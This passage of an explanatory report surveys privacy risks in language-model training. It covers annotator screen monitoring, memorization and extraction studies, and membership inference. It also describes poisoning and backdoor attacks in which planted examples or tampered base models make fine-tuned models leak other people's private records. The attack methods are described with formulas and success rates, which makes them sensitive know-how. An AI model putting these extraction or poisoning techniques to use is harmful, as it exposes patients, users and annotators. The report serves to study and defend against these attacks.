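| Screen images on monitored projects | About once a minute | Seven days, unless selected for an investigation |
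| Screen video | In some circumstances | Up to 90 days, with exceptions |

The monitoring tool records whatever is visible on the screen, including notifications, other browser tabs and information about third parties. Scale says the tool does not record from the webcam or microphone, and that workers switch it on themselves. These limits apply only to the monitoring tool and have no bearing on the allegations about the web trackers.

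Scale says that workers consent, but as Popular AI points out, its notice gives the company's legitimate interests, rather than consent, as the GDPR basis for screen monitoring. A worker who refuses monitoring can stay on Outlier and take unmonitored projects, but cannot do paid sessions on a project that requires it.

Outlier's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to share the data with affiliates and service providers. If a business partner set up a worker's account, the partner's administrator may have access to the information in it and control over it.

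### What surveillance can catch

Suppliers do have dishonest workers to catch. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Outlier and similar companies pay at each country's customary rates, so someone in a low-wage country can earn more through a European's account. The client then gets work from a person whose identity and skills nobody has checked.

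A single identity check does little to prevent people from selling their accounts, because they can pass it before the sale. Repeated face checks address the problem directly, which is the best argument for using them despite workers' complaints. Screenshots can catch another kind of fraud, in which annotators copy answers from a chatbot.

Identity checks and recordings of annotators at work are not much use against careful poisoning. A recording would show a verified person reading two answers and choosing one, whether that person was a saboteur or an honest annotator, and the supplier already has a record of the choice.

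The monitoring also creates a new dataset that could be stolen. Someone who works 40 hours a week on monitored projects would have about 2,400 screen images in storage at any time, even if Scale deletes each one after seven days. An intruder with six days of access, as in the Mercor breach, could copy nearly two weeks of images. The identity documents would be more valuable to an intruder, since they could cover everyone who had been in contact with Outlier in the past two years.

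Screenshots also copy the material that annotators are working on. If an annotator is rating a chatbot's version of a tenant's letter, the screenshot includes the letter. Even if the client strictly limits who can open the original conversation, the people who review screenshots for fraud could read the letter.

Handing identity checks to a specialist does not remove the risk. According to Techdirt's *data breach* page, it emerged in September 2026 that hackers had for more than a year had a live feed of every document scanned by one verification company, and that the breach exposed 153 million scans of driving licences. The company was not an annotation supplier, but Outlier's identity checks also leave document images with an outside firm.

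### Checks that need less stored data

A supplier often has to see sensitive data to carry out a check, but it doesn't always have to keep that data afterwards:

| Check | What the supplier must see | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a face to an identity document | Images of both | The result, and a code derived from the document number to detect duplicate accounts |
| Repeating the face check | A new image of the face | A reference image or face measurements, unless the worker shows the document again |
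| Hidden test questions | The worker's answers | A score |
| Comparison with other annotators | Everyone's labels | The labels and an account number for each worker |
| Detecting pasted text or unusual typing | The timing of keystrokes and any pasting, but not the words | A warning flag |
| Watching the screen | Everything visible | Nothing if software checks each image immediately; the image if a person has to review it |

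The code in the first row would still be personal data, but a thief could do much less with it than with a passport scan. Software on the worker's own computer could also analyze their typing and send the supplier only the result, although a dishonest worker might tamper with the software.

Keeping less data has drawbacks. If a supplier learns that fake videos have been getting past its face check, it cannot re-examine recordings it has deleted. Deletion can also hurt workers. Under Outlier's notice, Scale can suspend an account or withhold payment after an automated detection, and in severe cases a single screen image can be enough. A worker who wants to challenge that decision needs the image. A supplier could keep only the disputed images until the dispute is over.

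Investigating poisoning requires keeping records for longer, but the records can be less intrusive. A developer that discovers a backdoor a year after training needs to know which accounts supplied the suspicious labels and whether one person controlled several of those accounts. The supplier can help answer both questions if it has kept the labels, account numbers and codes derived from identity documents. It doesn't need a year of screen recordings, and it needs a person's name only to take legal action or warn other suppliers.

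## What a trained model reveals about its private training data

If a developer has trained a chatbot on the tenant's letter, parts of the text may survive in the model's parameters even if a supplier later deletes a screenshot of the letter. Someone who queries the chatbot might recover those parts without breaking into anything. How likely this is depends strongly on whether the developer trained the chatbot to imitate the letter, put it in a preference pair, or used it only as a prompt.

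### Memorized or guessed

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training example because it was trained on that example. Extraction means recovering the example by querying the model. Membership inference is a weaker attack that reveals that a record was in the training data, but not necessarily its contents.

| Measure | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | The model reproduces a long passage word for word | Misses copies with small changes |
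| Approximate memorization | The model produces a near-copy, for example one that differs in at most 10% of its characters | May count a copy with the wrong name or phone number |
| Counterfactual memorization | The model reproduces the passage and a model trained without it does not | Requires a second model |
| Membership inference | The attacker can tell training records from other records | The attacker must already have the record |

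A verbatim match has to be long to be evidence of memorization, because a short one can be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the standard minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a coincidence. Suppose a training file contains the Python expression "range(10)", and a tester shows the model everything except the closing bracket. The model adds the bracket, but any competent programming model would do the same, whether or not it had seen the file.

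A counterfactual test rules out this case, because a model trained without the file would add the bracket too. Retraining a model for every example would take far too much compute, so Pappu and colleagues used a single control model trained on none of the examples they were testing.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model continues a passage correctly by guessing. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. Half of the passages were in its training data. The other half came from entries dated after that data ended, and the researchers used them to estimate the false-positive rate.

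| Length of continuation | Passages in the training data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. At 50 tokens it accounts for almost none, and the one false positive turned out to be text the model had seen.

Even memorized text may be practically impossible to extract. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

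1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 10⁻²¹, an attacker needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe. But even a probability this small can be evidence of memorization if the model gives comparable unseen text an even smaller one. By this standard, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, another open model, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The 12.3% figure is the better guide to what an attacker can learn, although the 68.5% figure may matter to the legal question of whether a model is personal data.

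A chatbot can also repeat personal information that it never memorized. If the tenant types a phone number and the chatbot mentions it ten messages later, it has copied the number from the conversation. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this by telling models a piece of personal information, asking them to keep it private and then asking for it. Training on human preferences increased this leakage by 12% on average, probably because it made the models more likely to do what they were asked. Such leakage can expose the information to someone else using the same chat, but not to a stranger in a separate chat. The test therefore doesn't measure whether preference training makes a model memorize more.

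### What each stage of post-training retains

Pappu and colleagues at Google measured memorization at each stage of RLHF. They used Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and 6,554 Python programs written by a larger model. They used about half of the programs to test whether the model had memorized ordinary lines of code. They planted 100 invented file paths across many of the others, with each path appearing in about 15 programs. Each path contained a person's name and a project, to stand in for personal data.

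They then used the programs for different kinds of training:

| Use of the programs | Ordinary examples memorized | Personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model protects the data because the chatbot receives only a score for each answer it writes and never trains on the answers that the annotators compared. Pappu and colleagues tried to cause leakage by training the reward model to score the personal file paths highly, but the chatbot still did not reproduce any.

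The direct method was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of direct preference optimization (DPO). Models trained with IPO memorized ordinary examples about as often as fine-tuned models did, but very few of the file paths. A developer who tested only for leaked paths might therefore conclude that IPO was almost as safe as RLHF, and miss that the IPO models memorized whole lines of code about 20 times as often. Part of that difference could come from the models themselves, since Pappu and colleagues tested IPO on Gemma and RLHF on Gemini Nano-1.

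Prompts are a separate risk because the developer trains on them in the final stage of RLHF, even though it discards the example answers. The tenant's letter would be in a prompt. In one test, the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of prompts after 70 passes through the data. The rate stayed below 1% in further tests, which included a larger model, Gemini Pro, and ordinary text as well as code.

RLHF is less effective at removing what a model memorized earlier. According to the paper's abstract, examples memorized during fine-tuning "will, in the majority of cases, remain memorized after RLHF". But in one of its experiments, fine-tuning left 319 ordinary examples memorized, and only 43–47% of them remained so after reinforcement learning. The results for file paths fit the abstract better, except when the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model was very weak:

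| Strength of the penalty | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% |
| 0.1 | 46.8% |
| 0.005 | 12.6% |

Weakening the penalty removes some private text, but it can let the chatbot exploit errors in the reward model. In another experiment, a chatbot trained with the weakest penalty ended up answering everything with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python.

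Pappu and colleagues suggest that developers could use sensitive data to train reward models, since so little of it reaches the chatbot. This works only if the data stays out of the other stages. Li and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their models on the preferred answers before using the same pairs for preference training. A developer who does this exposes those answers to fine-tuning, the stage in which models memorize the most. Leakage rates are also low only under ordinary training conditions, and an attacker who can add examples may be able to raise them.

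### Recovering post-training data from open models

Pappu and colleagues gave their models the beginning of a training example and checked whether the models completed it. An attacker may not have the beginning, but Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found a way to recover post-training data without it.

Barbero and colleagues' method relies on the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's messages from the chatbot's. Developers usually introduce these markers during post-training, so a model associates them with post-training data. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then wrote a user message, often followed by an answer. They repeated this a million times and searched the model's published fine-tuning data, which has 939,000 examples, for the closest match to each output.

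Few outputs matched character for character. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, correct answer and working, but changed some of the wrong options. The two versions scored 0.70 on a standard measure of string similarity, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for approximate memorization. Barbero and colleagues instead used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the pair scored 0.99. They estimate that string matching misses at least nine in ten extractable examples.

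This estimate depends on what counts as the same example. For a company protecting its training data, a maths problem with different wrong options is still a copy. A letter with the wrong name and sum may reveal nothing about the tenant, but a reworded diagnosis can be as damaging as an exact quotation. The main results also lack a comparison with similar examples outside the training data, so some of the matches may be standard problems that any good model would write.

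There is more direct evidence that the extracted data is useful. Barbero and colleagues trained a new model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and on most tests it performed about as well as a model trained on the original data. The main exception was following instructions, where it scored 50% and the other model scored 66%.

Barbero and colleagues also recovered questions from a model trained with reinforcement learning, some of them word for word. This surprised them, because that kind of training doesn't directly teach a model to reproduce its prompts. Training made some questions about a million times more likely, although their probability was still only about 1 in 100,000. The researchers did not report what share of the questions the model had memorized, so their result doesn't contradict the low rate that Pappu and colleagues found for prompts.

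The method doesn't work directly on closed models such as ChatGPT. Someone who runs an open model controls all the text that goes into it, including the markers. A commercial service adds the markers itself and puts the user's message between them, so the user cannot leave the message out and let the model write one. An attacker would have to find text that the model treats like the real markers. Barbero and colleagues think this may be possible but did not test it.

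### Extraction from commercial chatbots

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes switched to other text, a small part of which it had copied from its training data. The team recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized, including one person's email signature and contact details.

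Among the commercial models the team tried, the attack worked only on that version of ChatGPT. The team told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing. They recovered pretraining data from the web rather than users' conversations or annotators' work, and could identify it only because they had collected nine terabytes of public web text to compare it with. A private conversation has no public copy, so an outsider who extracted one might be unable to tell it from text the model had made up.

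Later tests on commercial models also relied on published text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four chatbots in August and September 2025, by giving each the opening words and repeatedly asking it to continue. These are their best results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Share of the book recovered almost word for word | Did the team have to get around its safeguards? |
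|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also an easy case, because its passages may appear many times in the training data, and repetition makes memorization more likely. A letter about late rent might appear only once. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot's refusal to recite a text is poor evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text.

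Fine-tuning can also remove such refusals. Cooper describes work in which Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to reproduce *New York Times* articles from its original training. The more recent paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and other models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper disputes this figure because it counts matches of only five words, collected from 100 outputs per excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could reveal some of the wording. But Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

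### Finding out whether a record was used

The mere presence of a record in a dataset can be sensitive. If a developer trained a model only on conversations about self-harm, anyone who could show that a particular conversation was included would learn something about its author, even if the model never repeated any of it.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, developed a membership inference attack on preference data called PREMIA. The attacker already has a prompt x with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, and calculates:

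score = π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) − π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)

Here π is the finished model and π_ref is the model before preference training. The two ratios also appear in the DPO loss, and DPO widens the gap between them on every pair in the dataset, so a large gap suggests that the pair was in the training data. RLHF does not widen this gap directly.

The table gives the attack's AUROC, the probability that a random pair from the training data scores higher than a random pair from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

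| Preference data | Model | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews | Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

On the Stack Exchange data, the attack was very effective against the model trained with DPO and hardly better than guessing against the one trained with RLHF. The RLHF model also got a higher average reward, so its better privacy did not come from learning less of the task. On the film reviews, the larger model leaked little under either method. The task there was only to prefer positive reviews, which the model learned almost immediately, so it had less need to fit individual pairs.

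DPO has therefore protected privacy less well than RLHF here, and it also resisted poisoning less well in several earlier experiments. This is probably because DPO trains the chatbot directly on each preference pair.

To use PREMIA, an attacker needs the complete pair, the model's token probabilities and a suitable reference model. The attacker can get the last two if the developer starts from an open model and publishes the trained version, but can rarely get them from a commercial service. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 does not provide token probabilities, and that Google's interface for Gemini provides them for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

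### Leaks through a teacher model

A developer might try to protect sensitive answers by showing them only to a second model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and the second model, the teacher, indicates token by token what it would have written. The teacher can see a reference answer, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case, but the student can't. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

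Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, found that the student still reveals which records the teacher used. Looking at how probable the student finds the reference answer is almost useless, since the student never trained on that text. Their attack instead examines what the student writes. The attacker trains eight similar models without the record in question, has the student answer the prompt several times, and calculates for each token:

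d = log P(student) − highest log P(reference models)

A positive d means that the student assigns the token a higher probability than any of the eight models does. Only about 7% of tokens have a positive d, but the largest positive values come mostly from records that the teacher used. The attack averages d over all tokens and gives negative values a much smaller weight.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on 15 student models with up to about 4 billion parameters, using mathematics, medical questions and programming. The average AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. When the attacker could see only text and no probabilities, the AUROC still ranged from 0.66 to 0.85, so withholding token probabilities weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

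An attack with a high AUROC can still be wrong about many of the individual records it flags. The attack did best against a student trained on medical questions, where it identified 74% of the training records and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If an attacker tested 10,000 records, of which 100 were used in training, the attack would flag 74 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged records would be false positives.

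The attacker also needs the prompt, the reference answer, and knowledge of how the developer trained the student. In the main tests, the reference models were trained on the same kind of data as the student. With a different public mathematics dataset, the AUROC for one student fell from 0.92 to 0.77.

### Models trained on health records

The difference between copying text and revealing a fact is especially clear with medical records. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices, with names and dates left in. They chose patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient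 and asked it to write a clinical note.

The model might guess a diagnosis correctly from a patient's age and sex, just as it might guess a closing bracket. The researchers therefore ran the same test on similar patients whose notes had not been in the training data. In this table, AUROC measures how well the model's notes distinguished patients who had a diagnosis from those who did not:

| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
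|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The details in the last row are roughly what an appointment reminder contains, so a relative or someone in the billing office could have them. They work so well partly because the notes in the training data begin with the same details. With them, 95.9% of the model's notes contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens copied from the patient's records, and those notes drew on an average of 2.8 visits. The AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

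When the model indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. But about half of the patients in that test had had one, compared with 7.7% in the training data, so an attacker who tried random patients would be wrong more often. The AUROC figures also exclude notes that did not mention the diagnosis, about two-thirds of the notes in the abortion and HIV tests.

Counting copied words would overstate the harm, because much of the copied text was harmless. Under the same conditions, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's records. But doctors also copy text between notes on the same patient, and this repetition probably makes the model more likely to memorize private information.

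Ronaghi and colleagues left the patients' identities in the notes, so their results may overstate the risk for hospitals that remove them. They also tested the model before any training as a chatbot. That training might suppress the copying, or it might make the model more willing to answer questions about a named patient. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that a version of Llama 3 already trained to follow instructions still memorized health information when researchers fine-tuned it on identifiable patient records. They found the information in the model's outputs and checked each item against the original records.

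## Corrupting training data to extract other people's data

An attacker who can only query a finished model is limited to what it happened to memorize. Annotators and many users can also add to the training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can use this kind of access to extract other people's data from the same dataset.

### Making one record stand out

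An attacker who wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data needs that record's presence to make as much difference to the model as possible. Planting copies of the record would not help, because the model would then memorize it whether or not the original was there.

For example, an attacker can corrupt the training data of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by a majority vote among the most similar training items, so that a single query reveals whether a particular item was in the data. Suppose the classifier uses three neighbours and the target is a hospital scan labelled "tumour". The attacker plants two exact copies of the scan, one labelled "tumour" and the other "healthy", and a slightly altered copy labelled "healthy". If the original is in the data, the three items nearest to the scan are the original and the two exact copies, so the classifier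 returns "tumour" by two votes to one. If the original is absent, the altered copy takes its place and the classifier returns "healthy".

Neural networks have no exact tie to break, so Tramèr and colleagues added several copies of the target to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The model learns to predict that label, and the correctly labelled original becomes an outlier with a strong influence on training. In one test with a picture of a ship, models were at least 99.98% confident of the right label whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies added, models that had trained on the original were between 0.4% and 28.5% confident, and the others never exceeded 2.4%. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the model had trained on the picture.

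| What the attacker wants to learn | Records planted per target | Without planting | With planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a picture was in the training data | 8 | 7% of training pictures identified | 59% |
| Whether a person in census data is a woman | 16 | 1% of women identified | 30% |
| A six-digit number in a text | 64 | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses |

In the first two rows, the attacker wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other cases. The pictures that had been hardest to detect lost the most protection. With four planted copies of each, the attacker identified 43% of them, compared with 0.1% before, so resembling other records does not protect a record from someone who targets it.

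For the last row, Tramèr and colleagues hid random numbers in Wikipedia text and trained small language models on it. The attacker knew the text p before the number, tried all million possible numbers, and gave each number c a score:

score = log P(c | p) − average of log P(c | p) in comparison models

The subtraction lowers the scores of numbers such as 123456, which any model rates as likely. The attacker had also planted the same text followed by zeros, which made the model predict zeros and increased the influence of the true number. But the 230 figure applies only when the attacker can choose the text before the secret, for instance by designing a form that other people fill in. Planting the zeros cut the average number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5 when the attacker could not choose that text, and by 16 when the attacker could.

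### Facts about a whole dataset

An attacker may be more interested in the dataset as a whole than in any one record. Suppose several companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one of them wants to know whether its rivals' emails have become gloomy. In a simplified version of the attack, it contributes gloomy emails falsely labelled as spam. The filter learns to treat gloomy emails as spam if the rivals' data contains few of them, but not if it contains enough correctly labelled ones to outweigh the false labels. The attacker can find out which is true by checking how the filter classifies a few gloomy emails.

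*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) tests property inference, an attack that aims to learn how common a property is in the training data. The experiments used census records and emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker saw only the model's predicted labels and had to work out which of two frequencies a property had, such as 5% or 10%. When the attacker supplied 9–10% of the data, they were right more than 90% of the time. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits what a model reveals about individuals rather than about the whole dataset. However, the experiments used simple classifiers, and few annotators could supply a tenth of a large dataset.

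### Fifty planted examples

Most people who contribute to a chatbot's training data see only the text it writes and do not know what others contributed. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether such a person could recover other contributors' questions. Their attacker knew the general subject of the data but not which model the developer started from.

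The attacker contributed ordinary questions with their answers, then contributed each question again as the answer to a request for a question on that topic (quadratic equations, for example). This taught the model to respond to such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's. The planted questions covered only five topics, which the attacker chose because their questions resembled those on many other topics in public datasets. After the developer released the model, the attacker requested questions on a long list of topics and collected an average of 100 responses for each. The attacker made fewer requests on topics where another model could easily predict the responses, since predictable responses were more likely to be generic.

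Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models on 5,040 honest examples, with and without 50 planted examples. The table gives the share of honest questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word.

| Model | Mathematics, none planted | Mathematics, 50 planted | Mathematics and coding, none planted | Mathematics and coding, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 4.55% | 1.19% | 0.84% |
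| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.79% | 1.90% | 5.85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.38% | 8.84% | 1.84% | 2.28% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.85% | 3.15% | 1.21% | 5.97% |

The rise from 2.38% to 8.84% means about 445 recovered questions instead of 120. The effect varied widely, though, and one model leaked slightly less after the attack. Sending more requests also helped the attacker, who recovered 19.3% of the mathematics questions from Qwen2.5-7B with 100 planted examples and ten times as many requests.

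A larger dataset gave little protection. When Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of planted examples at 100 and increased the honest data from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, the recovery rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one setting and close to 6% in another. As in Souly and colleagues' work on backdoors, the number of planted examples seems to matter more than their share of the dataset.

An annotator who writes example answers could plant such records directly. An ordinary chatbot user controls only the prompts, so Furukawa and Oprea also tested an attacker who had to get a hosted chatbot to write both the questions and the answers. For Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, 100 examples planted this way raised recovery from 2.38% to 3.49%. With 100 examples that the attacker wrote, recovery was 8.44%.

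How much leaks depends heavily on whether the developer's software is set to train the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, as it was in the main experiments. When Furukawa and Oprea trained the model on the answers alone, fewer questions leaked. Planting examples then increased near-verbatim copies only slightly, and in only three of the four settings they tried. Looser matches, which preserve a question's meaning but not its wording, still increased in all four.

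### What an F1 score of 0.378 means

Furukawa and Oprea also tried to filter out the planted examples, this time with 100 of them among the 5,040 honest ones. They measured each filter by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best filter flagged 38.8% of the planted examples (its recall). Of the examples it flagged, 36.9% were planted (its precision) and the rest were honest contributions. This gives a combined score of 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. Five of the ten tests caught no planted examples, and a language model that judged each example's quality caught 4%.

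Furukawa and Oprea may have removed an obvious clue when they deleted duplicates before running these anomaly detectors. With 100 planted examples on five topics, the same request appears about 20 times in the data. A developer who looked for repeated prompts might have noticed the attack, although an attacker could respond by varying the wording.

### From mathematics questions to personal details

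The recovered records were mathematics and coding questions, not personal data. A question counted as recovered if its string similarity to the original exceeded 0.80, or 0.75 for the mixed dataset, so it could still contain wrong names or numbers. The attack was less reliable on a dataset of short general and financial questions, where it increased near-verbatim recovery from the Llama and Mistral models but reduced it from both Qwen models.

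*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that targets personal details directly. The attacker plants a few dozen harmless-looking sentences in the pretraining data. If the attacker expects a secret to appear in a biography, for example, these can be biographies of public figures such as Alexander Hamilton. The developer later fine-tunes the model on private data in which the secret may appear only once. The attacker could then extract details such as credit card numbers in at least 10% of attempts, and sometimes up to 50%. An earlier version, *Teach GPT To Phish* (Panda, Zhang and colleagues), considered a company that fine-tunes a model on private data and also keeps improving it with human feedback.

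Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, assumed that the attacker knows how a record is worded up to the secret, such as a sentence introducing Alice's Social Security number. The attacker plants that wording many times with random wrong numbers. Ordinary training would make the wrong numbers more likely, so the attacker adds a short string of tokens to the front of each planted record to reverse the effect. The string is chosen to maximise:

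cos(g_planted, −g_wrong)

Here g_planted is the gradient of the loss on the planted record, and g_wrong is the gradient for the same wrong number without the added string. When these gradients point in opposite directions, each training step on the planted record makes the wrong number less likely after the normal wording. Training on the real record makes the true number more likely after that wording, and the model memorizes it as the exception.

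Planting 100 records raised the probability that a small model gave to one target number from 0.003 to 0.44, so an attacker would probably see the number within two attempts. Al Mamun and colleagues report two figures for the best result across language models, 86% and 100% of secrets recovered, compared with at most 15% without planting. The secrets were invented, and the models trained on the data 20 times, compared with three times for Furukawa and Oprea's. Differential privacy stopped the models from writing the secrets, but an attacker who could measure the model's loss on chosen text could still pick the right number from a list of candidates.

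| Attack | What the attacker must know | Records planted | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | The text before the secret, and the model's probabilities | 64 | Half of the six-digit numbers within 230 guesses |
| Panda and colleagues | Roughly what kind of text contains the secret | Tens | Details such as card numbers, in 10–50% of attempts |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | The wording before the secret, and a similar model | 100 per secret | Most of the invented Social Security and card numbers |
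| Furukawa and Oprea | The subject of the dataset | 50 | Up to 8.8% of other people's questions |

Someone who wanted the sum in a particular tenant's letter would probably have to guess the letter's wording up to that point, which is plausible for a standard form but much harder for a free conversation. All four attacks also plant text that the model learns to predict, and none uses preference pairs. They are therefore more direct evidence of the risk from annotators who write example answers than from those who only compare them.

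### Base models that leak later

A developer that accepts no data from strangers can still leak private data if someone has tampered with the model it starts from. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor into open models by training them to repeat questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. After another developer fine-tunes such a model on private data, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from that data.

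The publisher only needs to query the finished product. In the most successful realistic test, Zhang and colleagues recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. When the publisher had a full list of the questions' first words, the figure rose to 94.9%. A developer can look for the backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training data, but a publisher can evade this test by using a meaningless string as the secret instruction. In that case, an ordinary request recovered 6.2% of the questions from a tampered model and 4.6% from a clean one, so the test did little to reveal the backdoor.

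Furukawa and Oprea obtained much lower rates with the same attack, between 1.0% and 5.7% on the financial dataset that both teams used. One likely reason is that they collected an average of 100 responses per opening word, while Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000. Both attacks work better when developers train on questions as well as answers, which Zhang and colleagues say is the default in several open-source training tools.

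Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, edited a model's parameters directly. They set a unit in the network to respond to very few inputs. When an input x activates the unit, the next training step changes the unit's weights w and its bias b as follows:

change in w = −η · g · x

change in b = −η · g

The learning rate is η, and g measures how the loss depends on the unit's output. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the private input. The same step normally switches the unit off, which protects the stored record from later training. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of records from text and image models this way, but only by reading the finished parameters. With queries alone, they could extract whole inputs only from simpler models, though they could tell with certainty whether a given record had been used in training. They tested models that classify text or images,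 not chatbots. A 2024 paper by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, also called *Privacy Backdoors*, found that tampering with language models made membership inference easier for an attacker who could only send queries.

Developers also combine models and run the code that comes with them. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a disguised model that leaks private information once a user merges it with others. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) is about tampering with a model's code.

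The people most exposed are those whose records go to an organisation that fine-tunes a downloaded model, such as a hospital, a bank or a small software company. The attacker also needs access to the fine-tuned model. A public chatbot is enough for Zhang and colleagues' attack, and publishing the parameters also allows Feng and Tramèr's. A developer that trains its own base model avoids the risk from an outside publisher, but not the risk from its own contributors. Other developers can reduce the risk from an outside publisher by downloading models directly from one they trust, as Furukawa and Oprea suggest. Patients whose notes a hospital uses for fine-tuning cannot choose the base model and are unlikely to know which one the hospital used.

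## Redaction, re-identification and differential privacy

A hospital can remove patients' names from medical notes before it fine-tunes a model on the notes. If it removes every name, the model can't learn any from those notes. But redaction software misses some names, and a reader can sometimes recognise a patient from the rest of the note.

### What Privacy Filter removes

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which screens conversations before the reviewers on Project Lily see them, is free to download. As OpenAI points out, it can run on the user's own computer, so a hospital could redact its notes without sending them to another company.

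The model reads a text in one pass and assigns each token to one of eight categories of personal data, or to none. The categories are names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step joins neighbouring tokens into whole names or numbers, which other software can then mask. Users can adjust this step to catch more personal data, but more harmless text is then masked too.

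In the model card, OpenAI (2026) describes Privacy Filter as an aid to redaction, "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". Its own tests show why:

| Test | Share of personal data found |
|---|---|
| Public benchmark in several languages | 98% |
| Medical and legal questions | 80% |
| Invented examples with a clue first, such as "this is my home landline number" | 86% |
| Similar examples with no clue | 58% |
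| Addresses with no clue | 21% |

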